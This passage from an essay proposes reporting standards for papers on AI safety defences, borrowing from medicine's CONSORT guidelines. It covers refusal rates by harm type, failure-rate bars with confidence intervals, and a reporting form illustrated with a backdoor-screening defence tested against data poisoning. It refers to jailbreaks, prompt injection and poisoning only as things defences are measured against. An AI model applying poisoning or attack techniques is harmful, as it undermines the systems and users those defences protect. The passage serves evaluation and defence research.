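They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using real conversations from WildChat. Their printed results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the formula, so the last column here is recalculated from their inputs.

| Type of request | Refused | Share of real queries | Answered per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
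| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The model refuses sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, yet it answers about six times as many sexual requests as violent ones. The calculation suits common harms but is of little use for requests about a nerve agent, because one answered request could matter more than all the others in the table.

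The scale of use matters too. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to teenagers who describe a suicide attempt, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and rated 12.5% of each model's responses as inadequate. They estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate rests on rough assumptions about usage, but it shows why the same failure rate might be acceptable in a small pilot and unacceptable in a product for millions.

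Yu and colleagues also suggest a safety margin like the one engineers use for bridges. If a 1% failure rate is acceptable for a given use and the margin is tenfold, the system has to fail less than 0.1% of the time in the test. The margin allows for what the test left out, though someone has to judge how large it should be.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of evaluation and safety. It recommends that researchers fix the number of attack attempts before testing and keep to a recorded version of the model. Authors also have a practical reason to report such details, because when a study omitted its attack budget or the cost of its defence, the review kept only a narrower, qualitative version of its claim.

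### The precedent in medicine

Medical researchers have long had to deal with relative results that sound better than they are. Since 1996, the CONSORT guidelines have covered what researchers should include when they report a randomised trial. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the latest version, a checklist of 30 items. Under this checklist, authors should give both absolute and relative effect sizes when an outcome has two possible values, such as death or survival.

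*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a related guideline, explains why it is useful to report both relative and absolute effects. A relative effect tends to vary less between groups of patients with different initial risks, so it is easier to apply elsewhere, but it can exaggerate a benefit when the outcome is rare. In the guideline's example, a trial of two stomach drugs, 18.3% of one group and 17.5% of the other died in hospital within 90 days. The researchers reported a relative increase of 5% and an absolute increase of 0.93 percentage points. The relative increase sounds small, but the absolute increase would mean about nine more deaths per 1,000 patients. The confidence interval for the difference just included zero, so the trial didn't settle whether the increase was real.

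AI researchers have less reason to trust that a relative effect will carry over. GPT-6 Astra's improvement against prompt injection was 18-fold on one test and threefold on another.

CONSORT seems to have improved reporting in general. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, which found that trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely on 25 of 27 items. This doesn't prove that CONSORT was the cause, since better journals may be more likely to endorse it.

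The rule on effect sizes has been much less effective. In *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, Rombach, Knight and colleagues (2020) examined 198 trials published in January 2019 that analysed a binary main outcome.

| What the trial reported | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Absolute and relative effects, both with confidence intervals | 8% |
| Relative effect only | 28% |
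| Absolute effect only | 17% |
| Only a p-value, with no effect size | 38% |

Other reviews have found similar results. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* (2026), only 8% to 20% of trials follow the guidance.

Rombach and colleagues think part of the trouble is that common statistical methods produce one kind of effect or the other, so authors believe they need two analyses. They suggest that journals either enforce the rule or relax it, since the event rate in each group plus one effect size arguably conveys the full result. On that basis, a rule for AI papers could start by requiring the number of attacks and successes, with and without the defence.

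CONSORT doesn't say how well a treatment must work. However, 33 of the 200 trials in Rombach and colleagues' sample were non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a chosen margin. Researchers compare the confidence interval with that margin and report whether the treatment passed. The margin is relative to the existing treatment, but the procedure would work equally well with an absolute bar.

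### A form for defence papers

A reporting form for AI defences could have seven lines. The last column of this table gives the entries for Metasift, which screens data for backdoors before training. The entries come from Abad and colleagues' independent re-test, not from the paper that introduced Metasift.

| Line | What authors would state | Metasift in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Who will rely on the system, for what, and on what scale | Blank |
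| Bar and its source | Highest acceptable failure rate, where it comes from, and when they fixed it | Blank |
| Threat model and budget | The attacker's access, knowledge and resources | Attacker poisons 0.5% to 20% of the data with published attacks; resources blank |
| Failure rate without the defence | Successes and attempts | Average over attacks and models |
| Remaining failure rate | Successes and attempts, with a 95% interval | CIFAR-100: 8.3% to 68.3%, depending on the share poisoned; ImageNet: 1% or less; intervals blank |
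| Cost to legitimate users | Lost accuracy, wrongful refusals, delay | CIFAR-100: 12.6% of ordinary pictures right, even with no attack; ImageNet: about 66% to 80% right |
| Verdict | Met, missed or inconclusive | Blank |

Abad and colleagues were comparing defences, so they had no reason to choose a use or a bar. But nobody can fill in the last line without those two. If a company needed attack success of at most 1% and accuracy of at least 65%, Metasift would pass on ImageNet against the attacks tested and fail badly on CIFAR-100. The re-test used each defence's default settings, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have improved some results.

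The verdict should depend on the whole confidence interval. Suppose the bar is 5% and the researchers try 400 harmful goals.

| Goals the attacker achieved | Rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 1.0% to 3.9% | Met |
| 12 | 3% | 1.7% to 5.2% | Inconclusive |
| 40 | 10% | 7.4% to 13.3% | Missed |

The middle result would look like a pass if the authors reported only the 3%.

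### Easy bars

Authors could choose a bar they are sure to pass. A form can't prevent this, but it shows reviewers the bar and its source. "Our customer's security team requires under 1%" is a better source than "we consider 20% reasonable". Readers who disagree with the bar can apply their own, because the form also gives the remaining failure rate and its interval.

A more serious problem is that authors, like companies, could wait for the result before setting the bar. CONSORT deals with this by asking trial authors to name the public registry where they recorded the trial, give the date, and report any important later changes. Registration would probably work less well for AI, because a medical trial can take years, whereas a researcher can attack a model in an afternoon and register the bar that evening. Having someone else run the deciding test after submission would prevent this.

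### Honest failures

Reviewers might reject a paper that reports missing its bar and accept a similar one that never mentions a bar. Both NeurIPS and ICML tell reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, but honesty doesn't make a result significant. NeurIPS's category for negative results also requires a surprising finding, and few people would be surprised that a new jailbreak defence falls short.

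Conferences could instead state that a defence may fall short of the standard set for it and still deserve publication, if the gain is real and the method is new or useful. ICML already grades soundness separately, so a reviewer can give full marks for soundness to a careful test with a disappointing result.

Registered reports would go further. Reviewers judge the question and the planned methods before the researchers run the experiments, and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Neither authors nor reviewers then gain anything from a flattering outcome. The drawback is delay, since ICML took about three months to decide on submissions in 2026, and a team that waited that long before starting might find its target model out of date. Registered reports would better suit large tests of whether a defence is ready for use than early work on a new idea.

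### The cost of strong attackers

Small research groups don't have enough computing power to run the strongest attacks. Abad and colleagues' successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, and the whole project used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. The successful runs averaged less than two weeks per defence, but these defences were for image classifiers, and attacks on large language models can take far more computing.

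A shared attack service could spread the cost of testing. A conference or public institute would keep a team to run a set of attack programs against every defence whose authors claim it is ready for use. Some of the groundwork exists, since USENIX already collects code at submission and has a committee that can check whether it works. NeurIPS asks reviewers of its competition proposals to consider whether the rules are fair to groups with less computing power.

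Authors could learn to defend against the service's attacks and no others. To prevent this, the organisers would need to keep some attacks secret and replace them often, and people would still have to adapt attacks to unusual defences. A group without access to such a service can still publish a claim limited to weaker attackers.

### Reviewers who can't judge a bar

Few machine-learning reviewers know how many successful phishing emails a bank can tolerate, and security reviewers aren't much better able to judge. In *The Experts’ Insights on the Peer Review Process of Evaluating Security Papers*, a conference chair says the field has no firmly established metrics for evaluating security.

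Reviewers can still check whether the authors set the bar in advance, whether it has a credible source and whether the interval supports the verdict. Hopewell and colleagues likewise say that CONSORT is a guide to reporting, not a tool for grading a trial's quality. For papers that claim a defence is ready for a particular use, an editor could add a reviewer from that field. Some papers with badly chosen bars would still be published, but a bank reading one could see which bar the authors had used.

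### More paperwork

Authors may also fill in the form only because it is required. When NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021, it said it wanted to place minimal burden on authors. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, ridicules what the checklist has become, including its "weird obsession with statistics", and points out that the 2021 version had a single line on statistics. NeurIPS typically doesn't reject a paper for a "no" on the checklist, so an author can decline to report error bars and still get published.

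The record of CONSORT's rule on effect sizes suggests that this worry is justified. Conferences could reduce the burden by requiring the full form only from authors who claim that a defence is adequate for some use. They could require everyone else who reports a tenfold reduction in an abstract to give the two rates there as well, which would be easy to follow and to enforce. Medical authors seldom do the equivalent voluntarily. Only 7 of the 198 trials that Rombach and colleagues examined gave both the relative and the absolute effect in the abstract.
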